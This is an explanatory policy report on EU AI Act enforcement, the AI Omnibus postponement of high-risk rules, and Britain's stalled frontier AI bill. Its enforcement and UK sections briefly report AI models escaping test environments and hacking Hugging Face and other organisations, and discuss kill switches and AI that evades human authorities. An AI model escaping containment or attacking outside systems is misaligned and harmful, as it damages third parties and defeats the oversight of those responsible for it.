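Suppose a company trains two models, each with more than 10^25 FLOP, and releases Model A in the EU in March 2025 and Model B in September 2025. A transitional rule in the original Act gives companies two more years to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before 2 August 2025, as Model A was.

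| Date | Model A (March 2025) | Model B (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | No duties yet under Articles 53 and 55 | Company must notify the Commission once it knows that training will cross the threshold |
| Release in September 2025 | No change | All duties under Articles 53 and 55 apply; no fines yet |
| 2 August 2026 | Still no duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Commission can investigate, evaluate, restrict and fine |
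| 2 August 2027 | All duties apply, with fines from the first day | No change |

Suppose the company publishes no training summary for either model. For Model A this is lawful until August 2027. For Model B it is a breach from the day of release, but for almost eleven months the AI Office can only discuss the matter with the company. From 2 August 2026 it can open a case. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million and one with a turnover of €500 million or less up to €15 million. The same limits would apply if the company failed to test Model B for cyber risk or failed to report a serious incident.

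Model A shows a gap in the law. If the company withdraws it before August 2027, it never has to meet the duties for that model, and two years is a long time for a frontier model to stay on the market. The gap was already in the 2024 text, so it is not evidence of a later retreat.

### The first requests for information

Shortly before the powers began, the Commission played down the change. "In one important way, nothing changes in August," it wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The dialogues would remain the "first tool of choice", and formal powers were for cases where talking was not enough. Researchers and campaign groups had urged von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to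 six months would probably set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

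According to Mondaq, the requests fell into two groups. Some went to developers of very advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and covered security, independent outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked these companies to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

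More than 30 companies had published no summary a year after the duty began, which suggests that many ignored a rule that carried no sanction. Not all of them necessarily broke the law, since some may offer only models from before August 2025. Larger developers seem to have done better. OpenAI said it was publishing training summaries to comply with the Act (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026).

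Virkkunen said that the AI Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it means the public cannot tell whether a company received no request because its work was good or because it was already talking to the Office.

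The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, may leave it unanswered and risks a fine only if it replies falsely. Under Article 101, however, model providers can also be fined for failing to comply with an information request.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office faced a harder case in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported soon afterwards that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. At the end of July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack had been "silence".

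The Commission did not publicly confirm that it was questioning the two companies until October, when Virkkunen said in Dublin that it had requested information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor customers' use of their models. The AI Office had first reviewed documents that both companies volunteered and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

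On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and no fine.

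It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that a model still in testing falls outside the Act. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

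The official's reading has support in the Act. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, so legislators clearly meant some rules to apply before release. But a duty to give notice of a training run is very different from a duty to keep tests contained. The official's condition about the EU market is also hard to apply, because an attack on an American company's servers may or may not count as an effect in Europe. That would explain why the Commission asked whether European organisations had been hit. If the courts reject the official's reading, the Act will still bind companies when they release a model, but it will do little about accidents inside their laboratories, where the most capable systems are often in use months before release.

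The pace so far is normal for the Commission. The closest comparison is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect in 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million only in December 2025. On that precedent, a fine against a model developer before 2028 would be quick, so the lack of one as of December 2026 is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules.

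Political pressure may matter more. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences. Nearly all the developers of models with systemic risk are American. Leicht's prediction that enforcement against them will prove politically fragile is still untested, and the decision on formal proceedings will be the first real evidence.

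### Staff, money and technical capacity

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people. By July 2026 it had 145, a Commission official told Soares. Most of them do not supervise frontier developers. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, while the other half of the staff worked in four other teams. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament earlier in the year that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The small difference may come from how staff were counted.

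Touzet estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The AI Omnibus has given the office more systems to oversee than its staff was meant to handle in 2024.

The Commission has asked for 38 additional posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter. The posts depend on the EU budget for 2027, though McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented them as an expansion already under way.

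The office's spending is harder to follow because it shares the funds of the larger Commission department it belongs to. One known item is a tender of about €9 million, which the Commission opened in 2025 for outside help with safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist working on the verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser.

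Before August 2026 the office could get access to a model only if the company agreed. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while European institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began. Those powers are now in force, but in December the Commission's spokesperson described its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI as only requests for information, which implies that it had not yet ordered either company to open a model for evaluation.

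## EU rules for high-risk AI systems: postponed

On 27 July 2026, the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the first of which were due to apply six days later. They now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models kept their start date. The regulation also eased several duties, gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and banned two kinds of AI tool.

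### A hiring tool under the original timetable

Suppose a software company with 400 employees and a yearly turnover of €100 million sells a program that reads job applications, scores them and gives employers a ranked list. A provider may exempt an Annex III system, such as hiring software, if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as this program does. From 2 August 2026 the company would have had to do the following before it put a new program on the market:

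- Look for ways in which the program could harm applicants, reduce those risks and test the result against measures chosen in advance. The program might, for example, mark down people with gaps in their employment, many of whom are mothers.
- Check that the training data suit the people the program will score, and examine them for bias. If the program learned from firms that had mostly hired men, the company would have to find and correct the effect.
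- Write a technical file showing how the program meets the requirements, and make the program keep a log of its own operation.
- Give employers instructions that state the program's accuracy and known limits, and design it so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it.
- Make the program accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing and corrections.

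The company would then have assessed its own compliance, signed a declaration and registered the program in a public EU database. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. After the sale, the company would have had to monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Employers who use the program must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the program is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the program played. The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

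### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also change EU data protection and cybersecurity law. The high-risk duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and to Annex I systems twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, they would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

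Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, turned these latest possible dates into fixed ones. The duties now start in December 2027 regardless of when the standards are ready. This gives companies certainty, but the delay is no longer tied directly to the official reason for it.

Legislators split the AI amendments from the rest of the package and hurried them through so that the new dates would take effect before the old one arrived, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Legislators were still negotiating the rest of the package then.

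| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III (hiring, credit, policing and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems, Annex I (AI in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, products already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
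| The same marking, newer products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| National test schemes ("sandboxes") in which companies try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

For some products, the loss of protection will last much longer than sixteen months. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. The hiring company's program would have to meet them in full if it launched in January 2028, but would never have to if it launched in November 2027 and its design stayed the same.

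The original Act contained the same exemption for systems launched before August 2026, and the Omnibus extended it to products launched in the following sixteen months. The effect will be smaller for software that companies rebuild often, although it is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change of design. Systems made for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as under the original Act.

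### Duties that became lighter

Several other changes will outlast the delay, so they count as cuts.

The hiring company benefits from one of them. The Omnibus gives "small mid-cap" companies some of the relief that the Act had reserved for smaller firms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but employ fewer than 750 people and have either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They may write a simpler technical file, and their fines are now capped at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3 million.

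Legislators also weakened the duty to train staff. Since February 2025, companies that supply or use AI had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" such understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had proposed dropping the companies' duty and asking governments to encourage training instead, but legislators kept the duty in this weaker form.

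A company that considers its Annex III system harmless enough for an exemption still has to register it. But the public entry no longer includes a summary of the company's reasons or a list of the countries where it sells the system. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners, who cannot, will find it harder to spot a company that exempts itself for weak reasons.

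AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Being a safety component is one of the main ways an AI system is classed as high-risk. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where product law already protects people as much as the AI Act does. It may remove the overlapping duties there, provided this does not lower the overall level of protection.

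The Omnibus left machinery to its own sector's law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent AI requirements for it. The regulation contains no fallback if the Commission is late. AI in a factory robot would then be subject to neither set of AI-specific requirements, although ordinary machinery safety law would still apply.

These cuts are modest. The core requirements for the hiring tool, which cover risk, data, records, oversight and accuracy, are almost the same as in 2024. White & Case advises companies that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

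### Transparency duties and a larger AI Office

The Omnibus left the Act's existing bans in force (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*), and the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

Only one transparency duty had a transition period, which has now ended. Companies whose image, sound or text generators were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a way that software can detect. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, but Parliament and the Council chose the stricter date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

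The AI Office gained work and powers as the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it supervises an applicant-ranking tool sold by the model's developer, while a national authority supervises the same tool if the hiring company builds it on someone else's model. As exceptions, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and most AI systems for policing and border control.

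For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to step in, and the office must answer within four months. These powers go beyond the 2024 text, but the regulation makes the office's "adequate resources" subject to the normal EU budget process.

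The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when they needed it to find and correct bias. The Omnibus also extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to other AI providers and to companies that use AI. More companies may now handle sensitive data, but the change also helps them detect bias, because a company can hardly check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

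### The bans on "nudification" tools and child abuse material

Parliament and the Council also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. In early 2026, users of Grok, X's AI assistant, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, initiated a ban on tools that make such images.

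The final text covers realistic sexual or intimate images, videos and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a tool made to produce such material, or a general image generator without reasonable safeguards that users can easily and repeatedly get to produce it. A general image generator with effective filters stays legal even if a user occasionally gets past them, but the company must then correct the misuse it learns of. Users break the law only if they use a tool in order to make the material.

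Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, the highest level in the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

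On that first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the operators of those nine sites had not closed them voluntarily.

Which authority has to act depends on the tool. The AI Office is responsible for Grok, because Grok runs on a model from the same corporate group and is built into a very large platform. A national authority is responsible for a small website that runs someone else's model, but several countries do not have one. In Die Grünen's *Schilling/Zorba/Grüne* (2026), Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared the result to a speed limit without speed cameras. Victims in countries without an authority can still go to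 court themselves.

### Late standards and missing authorities

In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators say they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were late. They also say that the changes help companies "without reducing the level of protection". The European Commission's announcement of the May agreement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), emphasizes competitiveness more.

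The standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to deliver them by the end of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and in October 2025 announced special measures to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026. In July 2026 White & Case still described many of the standards and guidelines as under development.

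A company may comply without standards, but doing so is risky. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not define it for a program that ranks nurses or drivers. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Otherwise, it has to persuade the authority with its own evidence. A small firm that guesses wrong could have to rebuild its product. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have only about eleven months to apply them before the new date.

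But the Commission shares the blame for the missing documents. The preamble also mentions late "common specifications" and guidance, which the Commission itself writes. The Act allowed it to adopt common specifications in place of standards if the standards bodies missed their deadline.

Governments have done worse at naming the national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. In early November 2026, six of the 27 countries had no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. UA.News reported that by 2 December Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none and eleven countries had temporary appointments. Belgium has chosen its telecoms regulator for the central role, but its parliament has not set a date to vote on the necessary law. The Commission has sent political letters to the governments concerned.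 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wants it to open formal legal proceedings instead.

The missing authorities are a weaker excuse for the delay than the missing standards. The governments that missed the deadline also approved the delay in the Council. Legislators also let the transparency duties start in August 2026 in countries without a supervisor. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that month that the rules on chatbots and deepfakes applied in Denmark, although the country had not yet named its national supervisor. The lack of an authority therefore cannot by itself explain why the hiring duties had to wait.

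The official reason also does not fit every duty that legislators postponed. A software company may need a standard to know how much bias testing is enough, but an employer can tell applicants that a program has scored them without one. The Omnibus delayed that duty too. Legislators could have let employers' simpler duties begin in 2026, although this would have complicated the timetable and left employers to judge for themselves which systems were high-risk.

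AlgorithmWatch's word "rollback" therefore fits some parts of the Omnibus better than others. Late standards cannot justify lower maximum fines for mid-sized companies, the weaker training duty or shorter public register entries. These changes were choices to reduce burdens, and they do not lapse when the postponed duties start. The critics of the delay are right that the preamble's promise of undiminished protection does not hold for people affected by high-risk systems before then. But the Omnibus keeps nearly all of the core requirements, which a plan to deregulate high-risk AI would probably not have done.

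In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the Omnibus as extending timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". That is a fair description of the requirements for most systems, but it omits the people affected by the delay.

The rules may still not take effect in December 2027. Companies could again say that they are not ready, and legislators have already changed the dates once, within nine months of a proposal. A second postponement would be harder to present as a technical adjustment, because Parliament and the Council deliberately fixed the dates and removed their link to the standards. In November 2026, civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

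### What people lack until the new dates

A job applicant in 2027 will still have some rights. EU law bans discrimination in hiring, and data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning may cover a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow.

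The applicant lacks protection before the harm happens. No AI-specific rule yet requires the software company to test its program for bias before selling it, keep logs or give the recruiter a way to overrule a score. The AI Act does not yet require the employer to announce that it uses a high-risk system. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but an applicant who does not know that software scored her will struggle to find them.

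It is less clear whether the right to an explanation already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone the provision that creates this right, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that defines these systems for Annex III does not apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore argue that it does not have to explain such decisions until then.

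The same gap affects people applying for credit or welfare benefits, pupils graded by software, and people assessed with AI by police or border authorities. Public bodies' duty to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them has also been postponed. People can rarely choose another police force or benefits office, so they depend on these safeguards more than a company's customers do.

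The delay leaves a smaller gap in protection for products, because a medical device with AI must still meet medical device law and a toy must still meet toy safety law. In the preamble, legislators list the further problems that the AI Act's requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Without those requirements, a scanner's tendency to miss tumours more often in one ethnic group could go undetected, although good medical testing may catch some of these faults.

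Under the Omnibus, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must request a company's AI Act documents through the national market surveillance authority. In a country that has not named one, they cannot make these requests, though they keep any powers they have under other laws to approach the company directly.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people after the harm had happened. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

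The directive addressed the difficulty that a victim seldom knows how an AI system works or why it produced a result. It would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the claimant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output, though the company could have rebutted the presumption.

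A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, is still in place. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it covers software in products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving fault if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their data. The directive also has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a person injured by a defective delivery robot could claim under it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program could not.

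The withdrawal removed no existing rights, but it ended the proposal rather than delaying it. Any new liability rules would need a new proposal from the Commission.

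## The frontier AI bill promised in Britain

By early December 2026, Britain's Labour government had neither introduced nor formally dropped its promised bill on the most powerful AI models.

### What Labour promised

In one sentence of its manifesto, Labour promised both binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its planned laws. It said it would seek to establish suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

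Leading developers had voluntarily agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the bill would make these agreements legally binding and the institute independent of his department.

MPs already knew the voluntary agreements were weak. Before the election, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

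The promised bill was much narrower than the EU's AI Act. It concerned a few companies and the testing of their models, and would not have helped a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software.

### Two years of postponement

Ministers first meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the press reported that they had delayed it to the summer. By June Kyle had moved it to the next parliamentary session, because he wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, officials did start drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, which was also meant to support growth. In July 2025, after the two delays, Baroness Twycross wrote of the government's "ambition" to legislate.

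In February 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said that it would "legislate where necessary" but carefully and "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). The manifesto had treated the need for binding rules as settled, but Lord Leong left it open and did not say what would make them necessary.

The new session of Parliament opened in May 2026 without the bill. On 16 July, the minister told peers who asked about AI legislation that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but Mondaq saw no progress on the bill under him and did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Labour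 could still keep its promise, because a government can introduce a bill that no King's Speech has announced, and this parliament can last until 2029.

The government has kept the promise in the other half of the manifesto sentence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, counts a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent among his achievements. Because the government found time to legislate against this harmful use of AI, a shortage of parliamentary time is a poor explanation for the lack of a bill to regulate the developers of the largest models.

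### What remains voluntary

This inaction matters where a law would have changed what a company had to do. Nobody lost an existing right, and no vote in Parliament marked the retreat.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. In Britain the developer may release it without showing it to the AI Security Institute, or even after the institute has found its safeguards weak. If the model escapes from a test and attacks another firm, no AI law requires the developer to tell the government. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts legal duties on the developers of such models.

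A cross-party committee of MPs described the same weaknesses on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. It lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of powers to obtain models or halt their deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so the criticism came partly from the governing party.

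In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, according to Mondaq. Testing was voluntary, so the company was free to skip it.

The promised bill would not have closed all ten gaps. Kyle's outline covered testing agreements and the status of the institute, while the committee also wants rules on liability, on containment inside laboratories and on models that anyone can download. British law would have had limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could not stop a laboratory in California from training a model, but it could make testing a condition of offering that model in Britain, much as the EU imposes duties on companies that offer models in its market.

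The American government is a further obstacle. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. A British testing requirement could not have overridden that block. It could only have let ministers keep an untested model off the British market, which would have disadvantaged British customers.

### The case for waiting

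Ministers mainly argue that the law should deal with AI where people use it. In a February 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan wrote that this was the right approach for the "vast majority of AI systems". Existing bodies, including the data protection, competition and communications regulators, would oversee these uses. This makes sense for software that screens tenants, since a regulator that knows the sector can judge the result.

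Relying on sector regulators works less well for frontier models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had sold a product that a sector regulator could examine. Because each regulator watches one field, none fully covers a model that can help with many kinds of attack. The phrase "vast majority" allows for exceptions such as frontier models, which were the subject of the manifesto promise.

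The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, raised a related objection on 14 September 2026. It found that the laws that could apply to AI focus on users rather than designers, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. The committee called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and models, a ban on some uses, and compulsory transparency throughout a system's life. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also wanted a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules.

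That would be a much broader law than Labour promised. It resembles the EU's AI Act and would cover privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions as well as frontier safety. A government could reject it as too broad and still be committed to the narrower bill in its manifesto.

Ministers have a better argument, which is that Britain gets access to models without a law. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The EU, despite having a statute, was still asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos that spring. Companies that cooperate by choice may also share more than a law would require, and Clifford's advice to preserve the trust the institute had built depends on this possibility.

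A company with a worrying model has the strongest reason to refuse a test, so voluntary access is least secure when testing matters most. The argument that compulsory testing would drive developers away has also weakened. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the Trump administration had that week ordered developers to submit new frontier models for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). If she described the order correctly, the companies already face the kind of duty at home that British ministers hesitate to impose.

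### Narayan's conditional offer

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, ministers spoke more openly about legislation. In his August interview, Narayan said they would consider binding rules if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. He named no event or test result that would show it had stopped doing so. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

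Narayan (2026) set out the government's position in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but that Britain would not "look to law alone". He asked developers to listen to their scientists' warnings and to hold back any system whose risks they could not control, but companies that ignored the request would face no penalty.

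He opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, whose inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's agreement. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state had no inspectors to enforce them. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, since the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no statute for them to enforce.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at its main measures. There was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", she said in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro). She also warned that a duty to report incidents might fall only on victims, such as hospitals and power companies, rather than on the company whose model caused the damage.

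### AI in the cyber security bill

The only government legislation to come out of this movement so far is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It also requires the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties apply to organisations that an attacker might target, and developing an AI model does not by itself bring a company under them.

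On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. It would help ministers find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would consult industry and then set out the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers in an act. The amendment partly addresses Polo's first complaint, since it would create a new power.

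Commentators disagree about how far that power reaches. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Jack Miller of the technology firm HelmGuard describes a narrower power in *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in late November. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

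Developers might therefore have to answer questions or, on Smith's reading, open their systems to inspection. Neither account mentions a duty to submit every new model for testing before release, which was the core of the promised bill. Much will depend on secondary legislation that ministers have yet to write.

Some peers wanted to go further and proposed a "kill switch", a last-resort power for a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. This power would have bound whoever ran the system, but only in an emergency, and it would not have governed how developers build or test models. The government rejected the proposal. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because people elsewhere could still develop or misuse the systems.

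That answer is right about models that run abroad, but it barely covers a dangerous system in a British data centre. An executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot raised a more practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a shutdown could do more damage than the incident. He argued that it is more useful to know which passwords and networks an agent can reach, and to be able to cut off only that agent.

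The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to UK Parliament.

### The private member's bill on superintelligence

Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill.

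The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. The bill would bind developers more strictly than any other British proposal. London-based Google DeepMind would have to comply, but laboratories abroad could continue their work unless other countries agreed to a similar ban.

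The definition depends on what a system can do, which a developer may not know until after training it. The controls on precursors would therefore matter more in practice than the ban itself, and they could affect ordinary frontier research long before anyone built a superintelligence.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined but said it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time to become law.

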